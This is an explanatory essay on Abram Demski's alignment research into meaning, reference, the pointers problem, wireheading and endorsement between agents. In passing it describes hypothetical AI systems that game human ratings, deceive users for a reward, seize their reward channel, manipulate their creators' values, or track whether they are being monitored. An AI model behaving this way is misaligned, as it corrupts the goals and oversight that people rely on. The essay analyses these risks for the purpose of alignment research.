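# Abram Demski on meaning, reference and agency

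## What makes a representation refer, and why it matters for AI goals

Abram Demski is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He works on agent foundations, the part of the field that looks for exact definitions of agency, belief and trust. He and Scott Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency*, which is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. A profile by the research-training program MATS, *Abram Demski*, describes his approach as mainly deconfusion, which means clarifying a muddled concept before building on it. One such concept is reference, the relation between a representation and the thing it is about. Demski also calls this relation "semantics", "meaning" or "aboutness".

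People usually picture beliefs as a map and the world as the territory it describes. In *Meaning & Agency*, Demski (2023) defines reference as the relationship between the two, which names the relation without explaining it. A paper map is about Paris because people drew it to show Paris and read it that way. Demski (2023) argues in *Teleosemantics!* that they can do this only because they already have beliefs about Paris, but beliefs are what the map analogy was supposed to explain. If beliefs worked like paper maps, every head would need a little map-reader inside it, and that reader would need another inside its own head.

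A map may not need a reader to be about something. It may simply be about whatever it fits best, as if a transparent map were slid over the ground until the features lined up. Demski objects that a good fit can be an accident, and that false beliefs fit badly but are still about something. A blindfolded person in Paris who thinks they are in London may have a detailed mental map of their surroundings, all of it wrong. A defender can answer that the person's years of accurate beliefs determine what the wrong ones are about. Demski doubts that the accurate beliefs always outweigh the wrong ones, and he dislikes a theory on which the meaning of one belief depends on every other belief. It is also unclear why only the map is about anything, since the information it carries about the territory is exactly the information the territory carries about it.

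### Meaning as evidence

The standard Bayesian account starts from communication and uses conditional probability. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A supposing B is true. It equals A's share of the total probability of the cases in which B is true. On the signal-theoretic account of meaning, an utterance means everything a listener can probabilistically infer from the fact that someone said it.

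In *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, Davis (2020) applies the account to an invented firefly that flies into a new patch of forest. The patch contains a potential mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash means a mate for certain. Then the predators evolve the same flash. Excluding the cases with no flash leaves 1/3 for a mate and 1/6 for a predator, so a flash now means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3.

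Davis tries out a definition on which a signal is deceptive if it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state and benefits the sender. When the predator's trick is new, its flash lowers the firefly's probability that a predator is there, which is the true state, from 1/6 to 0, so the flash counts as deceptive. Once the fireflies have adapted, the same flash raises that probability from 1/6 to 1/3, so it no longer counts as deceptive, even though the predator's behavior hasn't changed.

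Demski took this as a reason to reject the account of meaning. His first complaint, which he repeats in *Teleosemantics!*, is that the account cannot properly define lying, because the chance of a lie is already part of what the signal means. Defining a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false doesn't help, because the statement would need a meaning apart from what it signals, which the account doesn't provide. Davis reports a repair by the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, who take a signal's propositional meaning from the part of the game in which sender and receiver share an interest. Demski found this promising but not right, because it is hard to say, for instance, what "our interests conflict" would mean in a game where they never do.

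Some readers of Davis's post thought it overstated the difficulty. One imagined a population that is 49% good and truthful, 49% evil and truthful, and 2% evil liars. If a stranger says yes when you ask "are you good?", your confidence that they are good rises from 49% to about 96%. An evil liar gains a lot from this, even though everyone's probabilities are correct. The example shows that probability theory can describe how a liar benefits from lying. But as another commenter pointed out, it divides people into liars and truth-tellers before anyone has spoken, so it assumes the distinction in dispute.

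The second complaint concerns the difference between literal meaning and implication. In an example Demski gave in 2020, Alice wonders why Cedrick no longer visits, and Bob tells her that Cedrick has married. Alice can infer that there was a wedding, but also that the marriage keeps Cedrick busy, or that Bob thinks the visits would be improper. The conditional probabilities don't distinguish what Bob actually said from what else Alice can infer. Assuming that speakers share interests doesn't solve this, since perfectly cooperative speakers often imply things too.

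Conversation explains only part of how representations refer. In worked examples of signaling, the players usually start with a set of categories, such as squares and triangles, and the question is how words come to attach to them. But something must already make the thought of a square be about squares. This inner kind of reference matters more for AI goals, because people's values are built out of their own categories, whether or not they put them into words.

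### The pointers problem

Most of those categories are latent variables, quantities that nobody observes directly but that a model includes to explain what people do observe. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, uses depression as an example. Suppose five symptoms tend to occur together. One model links every symptom to every other, which takes ten links. Another adds a hidden variable, "depression", and links each symptom to that, which takes five. The second model is shorter and often faster to use, which is a good practical reason to prefer it. But it also assumes an extra fact about the world, something that could in principle vary while the symptoms stay the same, and many psychologists think there is no such fact, only symptoms that reinforce each other.

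People nevertheless care about depression, and not just about its symptoms. Their values are functions of latent variables in their models of the world, which is the core of what John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, called the pointers problem. In the idealized case, a person picks the action a that maximizes E[u(X) | do(a)]. Here X is the set of variables in the person's model, u is how much the person values each way those variables could turn out, do(a) means supposing that the person takes action a, and E is an average using the person's own probabilities. An AI that is supposed to help has to find out what, if anything, in the world or in its own model corresponds to X.

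Suppose a person wants a forest to be healthy, and an AI models the forest only as molecules. The person infers health from signs such as leaf color, birdsong and the number of young trees. The AI predicts the forest far better than the person does, but no variable in its model is called health. What should the AI aim at?

The AI could learn from the person's ratings of photographs. But it would then learn what makes the forest look healthy to the person, and it could score well by painting the leaves or keeping dying trees out of the frame. The person wanted the forest to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. The AI could instead replace its own model with the person's, but it would then lose the knowledge of chemistry that made it useful, and it would miss a soil disease that the person has never heard of.

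The remaining option is a function that assigns a degree of health to each arrangement of molecules. Many such functions give the same results for every forest the person has seen but different results for new ones, such as a dense plantation of a single engineered species. The molecules don't determine which function is right. That depends on what the person's concept of health refers to, and the person may have no settled view about the plantation.

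Wentworth argues that knowing what someone means is different from aiming at it. This answers the objection that a capable AI will know perfectly well what people mean by "a healthy forest", which has some force because language models already discuss the subject competently. Suppose an AI is trained to maximize how often its user presses a button, and the user promises a press in return for a design for a fusion generator. The AI could understand the request completely and still hand over a design whose side effects the user won't notice until after the press. One critic concluded that there are two problems, finding the right variable and getting the AI to care about it, and that language may help a lot with the first. That division seems fair, but it doesn't resolve the plantation case, since the word "healthy" doesn't settle it for people either.

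### When the model itself changes

De Blanc (2011) describes a similar, older problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's goal may refer to the states or objects of its current model, which he calls its ontology. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not mention them at all. The agent cannot plan until it has reinterpreted the goal.

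De Blanc notes that designers can avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's inputs, such as a reward channel, since those stay the same when the model changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them, which the agent may try to manipulate.

De Blanc's own method translates the new model's states into the old model's. A map φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's value is the average of U, the utility function on old states, under that distribution. To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a second map from old states to new ones, and adjusts the pair until each model, translated through the maps, predicts the other's transitions and observations as closely as possible. He measures closeness with Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure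 of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old interior cells. The translated goal is still to stand at the right end, as one would hope.

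This is an easy case, because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, which looks just like the second, the same map would give the new fourth cell a value of 1 and the new middle cell a value of about one half. The mathematics doesn't determine whether that is what the agent "really" wanted. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it covers only a certain class of models and isn't computationally tractable for large ones.

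In de Blanc's problem, one agent has both models, and its sensors and available actions stay fixed while the model changes. Wentworth's problem involves two parties, an AI and a person, and neither the AI nor its designers can directly inspect the variables in the person's model. They can observe only the person's behavior and perhaps their brain. The AI is also deciding for someone else when it translates the person's goal, whereas de Blanc's agent is at least reinterpreting its own.

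Demski's 2021 post brings the two problems together in his version of a ghost example. In it, people's whole morality, including honesty and not murdering relatives, rests on keeping the ghosts of their ancestors happy. What should an AI do for them if there are no ghosts? The people might stop believing in the ghosts but keep their values, abandon everything the ghosts had justified, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. An AI might correctly predict which they would do, but the people might not trust their own first reaction and would want help thinking it through.

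For this reason, Demski doubts that the best available translation between two models is the right target. Sometimes no good translation exists, and he would like an AI to fail gracefully when that happens. He would rather start by asking whose estimates the person has reason to trust. His later work on endorsement formalizes this idea of deferral.

### Wireheading and the other variants

Demski had earlier approached the problem through incentives. In AI, "wireheading" means an agent tampering with its own reward signal. The term goes back to a 1954 experiment, recounted in Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), in which rats pushed a bar that sent current into the reward center of their own brains. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) separates an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. The easy problem is that a standard reinforcement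 learner predicts its future reward and acts to increase it, so a sufficiently capable one has reason to seize whatever issues the reward. An agent designed instead to score its plans with its current utility function avoids this problem, because a plan to rewrite that function scores badly. The hard problem arises when the agent has to learn its utility function from people, who can also be manipulated. The agent may find it easier to change what they want than to provide it.

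An example in the same post raises the problem of reference again. Suppose someone uses labeled examples to teach an AI to build bridges. If the AI learns to classify camera images, it can meet its goal by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. If it instead learns to classify states of its world-model, it can reject the video because no bridge is there, and it can relearn the classifier whenever its understanding of physics changes. But another hypothesis always fits the data at least as well as "bridge": "the situations that people labeled as bridges for this system". More examples cannot rule it out, because people have to label those as well. Demski tentatively suggests having people judge imaginary cases in which nobody is labeling anything, which would require the AI to explain its model in terms they can follow.

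By 2021 Demski was treating the pointers problem as a cluster. In the background stands Goodhart's law, the tendency of an approximate measure to come apart from its target under strong optimization, which is why a near miss isn't good enough. Against that background he distinguishes five problems:

- Amplified values: people cannot inspect everything they care about, so someone has to say what a better evaluation by their own lights would be.
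- Compressed pointers: nobody can write out human values in full, so a short specification has to lead the system to learn them.
- Identifiability: the same behavior fits many sets of values. The researcher Stuart Armstrong showed that a preference for simple explanations doesn't fix this, and can even favor values with the sign reversed.
- Ontology mismatch: even exactly known human values come in human terms, which the AI's model may lack. Demski takes this to be Wentworth's main subject.
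- Wireheading and manipulation: a system that is still unsure what people value may profit from changing it.

He then adds a "very hard" problem of wireheading, which assumes that no safeguard can rule out manipulation. The best proposal he had seen, which he tentatively credits to Armstrong, is for the AI to delete the manipulative causal routes from its model and then plan as if its words could not change its creator's values. Demski doesn't know how to identify those routes, and he thinks the edited model could go badly wrong. Suppose that Sally built the AI and that Ben is exactly as suggestible as she is. The AI would plan as if a sentence they both hear could sway Ben but not Sally, and its plans might then make no sense in the real world.

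## Meaning as what a symbol has been optimized to reflect

Demski's answer belongs to teleosemantics, a family of philosophical theories that explain meaning through purpose. He heard of it from the philosopher Steve Petersen, and in *Teleosemantics!* he calls it probably his biggest change of mind in a year. In his version, a symbol means what it has been optimized to reflect accurately. Optimizing a symbol, loosely, is selecting or adjusting it because of how well it matches something, as a person does when choosing words or a brain does when revising beliefs. Demski describes the result as a map that draws itself. He made this loose sense of optimization exact in *Meaning & Agency*.

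If beliefs get their meaning from optimization, they don't need a map-reader to interpret them. A brain keeps adjusting its beliefs to fit the world, and natural selection favored such brains because accurate beliefs help animals survive. Natural selection itself has no beliefs, so the regress of map-readers ends there.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a doubt about this. Teleosemantic theories usually require that some mechanism use a state to guide behavior, and a system with such a mechanism arguably already has the organization whose origin needs explaining. But simple kinds of use don't seem to require any prior meaning. Suppose a molecule in a bacterium changes shape near sugar, and the change makes the bacterium swim toward the sugar. Natural selection can favor that molecule without anything interpreting it. The point at which the molecule starts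 to represent sugar may be vague, but that vagueness doesn't create a regress.

Optimization also explains why a map of Paris is about Paris and not the other way around, even though the two carry the same amount of information about each other. The mapmaker changed the map to fit the city. Demski admits that the idea of optimizing for fit may hide complications, and blueprints are one. A builder changes a house to fit the blueprint, so a literal reading of the definition makes the house a representation of the blueprint. Philosophers usually treat plans and desires as a separate kind of representation, which the world is supposed to fit. Demski's definition suits beliefs and statements but needs an addition to cover goals.

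Teleosemantics has less trouble with false beliefs than the best-fit theory does. The blindfolded person's brain is trying, and failing, to match the nearby streets in Paris, so their beliefs about what is around the corner are about Paris. Their concept of London is still about London, because years of learning shaped it to match that city. The theory also excludes accidental matches, such as a cracked pavement that happens to resemble the street plan of Paris, because nothing shaped the cracks to match the city. Demski also likes that the theory can interpret symbols individually. If someone writes a love letter on a map, a best-fit theory has to find one interpretation for all the marks, while teleosemantics can treat the letter and the streets separately.

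### Literal meaning, implication and lies

Suppose someone notices that a friend's hair is a mess and says so without thinking. The speaker chose the words to match the state of the hair, so the words mean only that the hair is a mess. The friend may infer that the speaker dislikes them, or feels close enough to tease them, but the speaker didn't choose the words to match either of these. This separates literal meaning from implication, a distinction Demski found missing from the signal-theoretic account. The distinction works less well for tactful speakers, who choose their words with the implications in mind.

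Lies are harder for this account to explain. Someone who falsely says "the sun is green today" hasn't chosen those words to match the sun, so the liar's own effort can't give the words their obvious meaning. Demski acknowledged this problem in 2023, having already raised it against the signal-theoretic account. He could define a liar as someone who tries to give the audience a belief that the speaker doesn't hold, but he still needed to explain what the liar's words literally mean.

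In *Teleosemantics & Swampman* (2025), he answers that the linguistic community optimizes words too. People object to lies and correct each other's mistakes, sometimes pedantically, when everyone has already understood. This work maintains a shared map of the world and ties the word "green" to green things. He also considers the view that words mean whatever the speaker is trying to make the listener think, but then the listener's thoughts would get their meaning from what they communicate in turn, perhaps to the listener's future self, and so on forever.

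The appeal to the community handles ordinary lies well. Perhaps nobody has ever said "the sun is green today", but people have maintained the standard use of its words and grammar, which settles what the sentence means. The case of a royal court where everyone must say that the king is healthy is harder. Nobody there picks the sentence for its accuracy, and nobody corrects it. It still seems to mean that the king is healthy, presumably because people use "healthy" accurately about everyone else. If they stopped doing that too, the word might well lose its meaning, much as "fine" nearly has in reply to "how are you?". These verdicts seem right, but they make the meaning of a courtier's sentence depend on how a whole population uses its words, and Demski had objected to that sort of dependence in best-fit theories.

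On this view, a word can also have more than one meaning at once, depending on whose optimization one considers. If Demski says "wire" when he means a hose, a listener can correctly say that he means hose. It is also correct that "wire" doesn't mean hose, because the community's much more powerful optimization works against his. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a claim about meaning can't be wrong until someone specifies the optimizer. For an AI system, the candidates include the training process, the developers, the users and perhaps the system itself.

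### Swampman and two senses of "optimized"

Teleosemantic theories usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. A standard example, which Wentworth and Petersen (2025) discuss in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, is the heart. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so only the pumping is a function. The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains purpose this way, and her account allows for failure, because a heart that stops is still supposed to pump. Karen Neander's version applies this to brain states, so a false perception is a kind of malfunction.

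Demski is less interested in the biology. A language model gets its features from a training algorithm written by people, who are themselves products of evolution, but he sees no need to include evolution in the definition. He also considers his theory the same idea as what the AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar calls "reference maintenance". When a laptop's battery indicator reads 84%, the reading carries information about a number in the software, recent measurements of current, and the charge in the battery. The designers added corrections for noise and drift so that the reading would keep following the charge, and this work makes the charge the reading's referent. Kumar's term emphasizes ongoing work, though, while "has been optimized" refers to the past.

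Swampman, a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, shows why the difference matters. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living man. Swampman talks and acts just as the man would, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. Demski had written that Swampman's thoughts are still about things, because "he is trying to have accurate beliefs" explains them well, just as the desire to win explains a chess grandmaster's moves. James Diacoumis, a reader, objected that nothing had actually optimized the thoughts. He argued that describing Swampman as if something had optimized them meant giving up teleosemantics.

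Demski responded by separating two senses of "optimized". Something is historically optimized if an optimizer shaped it in the past. It is structurally optimized if assuming that it serves some purpose predicts its features well, whatever its origin. Swampman's thoughts are only structurally optimized, and so is a message that forms by accident. For example, with enough gas in the universe, some atoms somewhere will briefly spell out "1+1=2". The hypothesis that gas contains meaningful messages predicts that patch very well at that moment, but predicts gas very badly overall. Demski tends to think, though he isn't sure, that the poor overall fit doesn't count against the message being structurally optimized, because a theory of meaning should be able to judge things individually.

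If meaning requires historical optimization, the gas means nothing, but Swampman's thoughts also mean nothing when he first appears. Demski is mostly willing to accept this, since the case requires a miracle and has little to do with AI safety. He cites David Papineau, who treats teleosemantics as a theory about the actual world, like the theory that water is H2O. Imagining another chemical that behaves like water doesn't refute the theory that water is H2O. *What Really Lives in the Swamp?* (Richmond 2025) defends outlandish cases like Swampman against Millikan and others, arguing that they can illustrate how scientific reasoning works even though they aren't examples of what science studies.

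The verdict on Swampman needn't last long, because once he looks around, his brain begins correcting his beliefs, and a brain is an optimizer too. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) report a similar answer from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who thinks Swampman's states acquire content as he interacts with the world and learns from the results. Oddly, Swampman's thoughts about the swamp would then soon be meaningful, while his apparent memories of Paris might be about nothing until he had some reason to check them.

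Historical optimization also makes every purpose look as if it must come from an earlier one. A hammer gets its purpose from people, people get theirs from evolution, and one may ask where purpose originally came from. Demski thinks this is a search for something that doesn't exist. The question hardly arises with structural optimization, because weakly purposeful processes can appear by chance and select for more purposeful ones. But anyone who chooses structural optimization has to accept that the gas really does mean that one and one make two. Demski leaves the choice between the two open and says his discussion was too loose for firm conclusions.

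Diacoumis wants to count Swampman's thoughts as meaningful, but not the gas. He locates content in the relation between a system that produces a state and a system that consumes it, and he doesn't require either to have a history. In a frog, the visual system produces a state when a fly passes, and the motor system consumes that state by snapping the tongue. Swampman has both systems, but the gas has no producer, so a passing reader can only bring their own meaning to it. This account handles both cases, but it makes errors harder to identify. If the frog also snaps at a small pellet, the state has played the same causal role, and without a history it is hard to say why the state means "fly" and not "small moving thing". Diacoumis concedes that many different consumers might fit the same producer. Hundertmark (2023) argues in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* that every version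 of teleosemantics without history faces a dilemma.

### What a network's internal states mean

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, often look for features, which are patterns of activity that appear when some concept is present. Suppose a feature fires on pictures of dogs and sometimes on pictures of foxes. It may mean "dog" and be wrong about the foxes, or it may mean "dog or fox" and be right every time. The correlations between pictures and activity are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which meaning is correct. Wentworth and Petersen make this point with a horse and a cow seen at night, and argue that much of interpretability research ignores the problem.

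Landau and Keren argue that agreement between networks can't determine what any internal state represents, because two networks may agree perfectly and both fire on foxes. They are replying to researchers who found that large models trained on different data increasingly agree about which inputs are similar, and who suggested that the models are converging on a single underlying reality. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a structural match between a model's states and some part of the world isn't enough either. The model has to exploit the match in a way that explains its success at a task.

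Wentworth says teleosemantics would instead have researchers examine what training optimized the feature for, as well as what it does now, though he isn't sure this is the right approach. If the training pictures included foxes labeled "not a dog", training would have penalized confusing the two, so the feature arguably means "dog" and sometimes errs.

If the training data contained no foxes, however, the history doesn't settle whether firing on one is a mistake. One commenter on the dialogue objected similarly that perhaps none of a person's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, so nothing selected against mistaking one for a horse. The commenter suggested looking at future selection, such as a friend pointing out the horns. Others noted that training acts on the whole network. A feature that fires on foxes may do no harm if later layers correct it, and a network could in principle recognize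 everything perfectly using detectors for strange mixtures of objects. In that case, there may be no clear answer to what a single feature is for.

Another commenter focused on predictions instead. A person who mistakes a cow for a horse expects to see a horse when someone shines a flashlight on it, and that expectation is wrong whatever evolution selected for. Wentworth said that a similar view, on which beliefs are about future observations, was much closer to his own. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also locates error in how a system works now. If a network nearly implements a simple procedure for comparing two shapes, but treats two different shapes as the same and gives the wrong label, it is natural to say that it has misrepresented them. Both suggestions are useful, but neither avoids the problem entirely. A prediction must itself be about something,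 and a more complicated procedure might describe the same network with no errors, so there must be some reason to favor the simpler description.

Philosophers disagree about whether training can connect a language model's states to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that it can. For a state to be connected to something in the world, they say, it must carry information about that thing, and training must have selected it for carrying that information. Text carries the information indirectly, through the people who wrote it, but most people also know about enriched uranium only from others. Fine-tuning can select such states when human judges prefer factually accurate answers and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of them.

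More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text can be enough in narrow domains. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in transcripts of Othello games. It developed an internal record of the board, and when researchers flipped a piece in that record, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) interprets the same training less generously. It argues that predicting text makes a model's features represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward what people believe. This objection looks strong under Demski's definition. Training rewards a false answer when a judge mistakes it for a true one, so where truth and belief differ, the model is optimized to reflect belief. Demski's bridge-building AI had the same difficulty with human labels. The objection is weaker when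 the reward depends on what actually happens. Coelho Mollo and Millière have since pointed to robot-control models that are rewarded for successful action, and a robot that misjudges where a cup is will miss it whatever anyone believes.

They also describe a "Swamp LLM", an untrained network that by coincidence starts with exactly the same parameters as a trained one. In their view its states represent nothing, because without a history there is no basis for calling some of its outputs correct and others mistaken. But the two networks would behave identically, so if the trained one would deceive its users, the Swamp LLM would too. Someone deciding whether to run the Swamp LLM would want to interpret its states the same way as the trained network's.

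*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) therefore proposes looking at present use. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, a component's function is whatever it contributes to that, even if training rewarded something else and nobody knows the component exists. The paper compares this to Roman concrete, whose minerals formed structures that resisted seawater, as the builders wanted, though they knew nothing about the structures. The proposal fits much of what interpretability researchers do, since they usually want to know how a model performs its current task. It fits safety research less well. A state that tracks whether anyone is monitoring the model may contribute nothing to what users want, and so have no such function, even though it is among the states a safety researcher would most want to read.

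Training history, present use and the model's own predictions can therefore give the same feature different meanings. Since Demski lets meaning depend on the optimizer, he doesn't have to choose one of the three for every purpose. The choice depends on what a researcher is trying to find out, which for Demski is often whether an AI is honest.

He frames this as the problem of bringing AI systems into the human linguistic community, whose members must be able to tell when a speaker is lying. His account suggests comparing what an AI's words mean, which the community determines, with what its internal states mean. If a network writes that a picture contains no dog while its dog feature is active, it may be lying. But if the feature means "dog or fox", the statement may be sincere, so a lie detector needs a solution to the misrepresentation problem.

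It also isn't obvious why a capable AI would be honest. Demski cites a book, *Communicative Action and Rational Choice*, on the difficulty of explaining linguistic communities with standard models of rational agents. An agent that chooses every sentence for its consequences seems never to choose one for its accuracy, so its choices would give its sentences no meaning in Demski's sense. He doesn't accept this, because such an agent could still pursue accuracy as a subgoal, as people often do, but he would like a more detailed picture of how that works. People also deceive each other when they can get away with it, so he isn't reassured by proposals to raise an AI like a child.

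A more basic question is what makes anything count as having a purpose. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Kumar asks how standards of correctness could arise from purely causal facts. Demski commented that he doesn't expect an answer that ignores context. Many different materials can do the same job, and the symbols of a language have little connection to their meanings, so an object's physical makeup reveals little about its purpose. He suspects a theorem could be found showing that whenever it is useful to treat something as having a purpose, one can also treat it as having beliefs.

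## Endorsement as a test for beliefs, choices and agency

In *Meaning & Agency*, Demski approaches purpose by describing what it takes for one agent to see another as an agent. Demski wanted a mathematical version of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Taking that stance toward something means seeing it as an agent and predicting what it will do by supposing that it has beliefs and goals.

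Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, had already proposed a way to measure optimization power. Suppose a friend is driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the turns, but he is confident they will arrive soon. To measure the friend's skill, he estimates how likely a driver who turned at random at each junction would be to arrive as fast. If the probability is about one in a thousand, the friend has about ten bits of optimization power.

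Demski objects to the random driver because Yudkowsky doesn't believe that his friend drives randomly. If Yudkowsky sampled trips from his actual beliefs, the turns would vary but nearly every trip would end promptly at the airport. To get the random driver, he has to remove the friend's competence from his beliefs while keeping the streets and traffic the same, which requires already knowing which part of the world is the agent. So the measure can only check something already suspected of being an agent. A reader replied that people easily set aside a person's competence in this way, for example when they compare a friend with a typical person. Demski agreed, but doubted that anyone could write down the procedure without building an agent detector into it.

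### From beliefs to choices

Endorsement uses the observer's honest beliefs instead. Roughly, Alice endorses Bob's conclusion if she would take it as her own on learning it. Let P1 be Alice's probabilities and P2 be Bob's. Alice belief-endorses Bob about X if, for each probability p that he might report,

P1(X | "P2(X) = p") = p.

The quotation marks stand for a translation. Bob's probabilities are a mathematical function, but Alice's model of the world contains only events, such as Bob's brain being in a certain state or Bob saying a number aloud. The translation picks out the event in her model that counts as Bob having probability p. Until Alice interprets Bob's state, it is just another variable to her, like the height of the mercury in a thermometer.

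Suppose Bob peeks at a fair coin and reports a probability of 0.99 for heads. Alice hasn't looked, so she starts at 0.5. If she thinks the coin shows heads 99% of the time when Bob says this, she moves to 0.99 and endorses the report. If she thinks such reports are right only 80% of the time, she moves to 0.8. She has learned a lot from the report, but she doesn't endorse it. Bob learns nothing from Alice's 0.5. Demski considers this asymmetry important because an agent that could endorse only opinions identical to its own could never improve.

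Choices need a different definition. If a prize is behind one of three numbered doors, an average guess of 2 may mean that Bob is sure of door 2, or that he can't decide between doors 1 and 3. Demski therefore introduces a choice function, C, a procedure that takes a set of actions A, a goal U and some beliefs, and returns an action. The simplest one picks the action with the highest expected value. Demski also allows cruder procedures, since an observer with limited computing power should still be able to recognize an agent with similar limits. In selection endorsement, both choices aim at Bob's goal:

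C1(A | "C2(A) = a") = a.

In other words, if Alice were pursuing Bob's goal and learned that he had chosen a, she would choose a too. She doesn't have to share his goal. A chess player facing a grandmaster wants the grandmaster to lose, but would copy the grandmaster's moves if playing the grandmaster's side.

In selection endorsement, how good a choice is depends only on the choice itself. Control endorsement has the same formula, but a choice's value may also depend on the rest of the world. For example, one can describe a smart thermostat as selecting whichever setting, on or off, scores best on a formula over its own readings, but the formula then has to include all the thermostat's information about how the house heats up. Describing the thermostat as trying to control the temperature of the house, which it has to estimate, is usually simpler. Control endorsement is Demski's version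 of the intentional stance. If Alice control-endorses Bob as pursuing some goal, she sees him as an agent.

Beliefs then become a special kind of choice. For example, Alice might have to report a probability of heads and receive a penalty equal to the squared distance between her report and the truth, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that she does best on average by reporting what she believes. If she believes 0.8 after hearing Bob, her expected penalty is 0.16 for reporting 0.8 and about 0.196 for repeating his 0.99. So she won't copy him, and the test for choices agrees with the test for beliefs.

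Endorsement gives the theory of meaning the notion of optimization it lacked. Demski holds that we see meaning in something when we endorse it with respect to the goal of accuracy. The test depends on how Bob's states relate to the world in Alice's model, so the history of those states matters only as evidence. This makes the test closer to the structural sense of "optimized" than to the historical one. For example, Alice could endorse Swampman's opinions about the swamp as soon as she expected them to be accurate.

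However, the test is easy to pass if Alice can choose the translation freely. She could read Bob's "0.99" as "0.8" and endorse him after all. She could even read a stone as permanently reporting 0.5 for heads, which is what she believes. The same problem applies to goals, since a stone always succeeds if its goal is read as whatever it does. A natural restriction is to require one fairly simple translation to work for many questions. Bob meets this requirement because ordinary English covers thousands of topics, whereas the stone needs a new reading for each.

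Another difficulty is that every definition relies on Alice's own beliefs. If Bob's states count as beliefs because Alice would adopt them, something must also make her states beliefs, or the account again depends on the little map-reader. Demski says he is borrowing the notion of belief from other theories for now. He hopes for a theorem that treats the observer and the observed as the same kind of thing and justifies the notion of belief it started from.

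### Ranking advisers

Endorsement is all or nothing, whereas Yudkowsky's measure has degrees. Demski recovers some of those degrees with conditional endorsement. Suppose Alice endorses Bob and Carol separately. If she learns both their choices and still follows Carol, she endorses Carol given Bob, and evidently trusts Carol more. Demski expected this relation to be transitive, which would put advisers in a consistent order, but he hadn't checked.

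A reader found a counterexample. In it, you win if your action matches a hidden fair coin. Y peeks at the coin and plays the matching action, but fails 1/4 of the time. Z does the same and fails only 1/100 of the time. X plays 1 if Z has failed and 0 otherwise.

If you see X and Y, you follow Y, because X tells you nothing about the coin. If you see Y and Z, you follow Z, because Z is right about 97% of the time when the two disagree. Transitivity would then require you to follow Z when you see X and Z. But when X plays 1, you know Z has failed, so you do the opposite of what Z did.

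Demski accepted the counterexample and wondered whether another measure could be transitive. The reader suspected that such cases would arise whenever advisers carry information about each other, but thought it would be too strong to require independence. The counterexample is realistic, since anyone overseeing an AI would want a monitor like X, which knows nothing about the question but can tell when the expert is wrong. Such a monitor doesn't fit well into a single ranking of advisers by trustworthiness.

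### Total trust

Philosophers had studied a similar relation under the name Reflection. Bas van Fraassen's original principle requires people to endorse their own future beliefs. Demski doesn't treat endorsement as a requirement, since someone who plans to be drunk on Friday night shouldn't endorse the opinions they will have then.

Another reader suggested that the relation Demski wanted was total trust, which Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) develop in *Deference Done Better*. The paper starts from the fact that some experts are modest, meaning they aren't certain their own opinions are the ones to defer to. Suppose you think a and b are equally likely. An expert assigns a probability of 0.9 to a if a is true, and 0.2 if b is true. If you hear "0.9", you can be certain of a, so you don't endorse the number. But the expert is closer to the truth than you are in both cases, and you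 would rather let the expert make any decision that depends on a or b than make it yourself without advice.

You totally trust an expert if, for every quantity X and every threshold t, learning that the expert's estimate of X is at least t would make your own estimate at least t. Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert exactly when you would prefer the expert to make every decision for you, using your values. Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on any reasonable measure.

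Total trust is closely related to control endorsement. If you totally trust an expert and learn only that the expert rates one option at least as highly as another, you will also rate it at least as highly. With two options, you would therefore copy the expert's choice. With more options, one relation can hold without the other. For example, if the decision is which probability to report for a under the squared penalty, the expert picks 0.9, but you would pick 1 after hearing the expert's choice.

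Bob's 0.99 fails both tests if he is right only 80% of the time. He would take a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $10 on tails, while Alice would expect to lose $1.20 on it. But total trust is compatible with some miscalibration. *Local Trust* describes an adviser who is overconfident whenever she is 75% sure, but whom you should still allow to decide, whatever the stakes. You have to choose whether to delegate before you know how confident she will be, so your choice should depend on how well she does overall.

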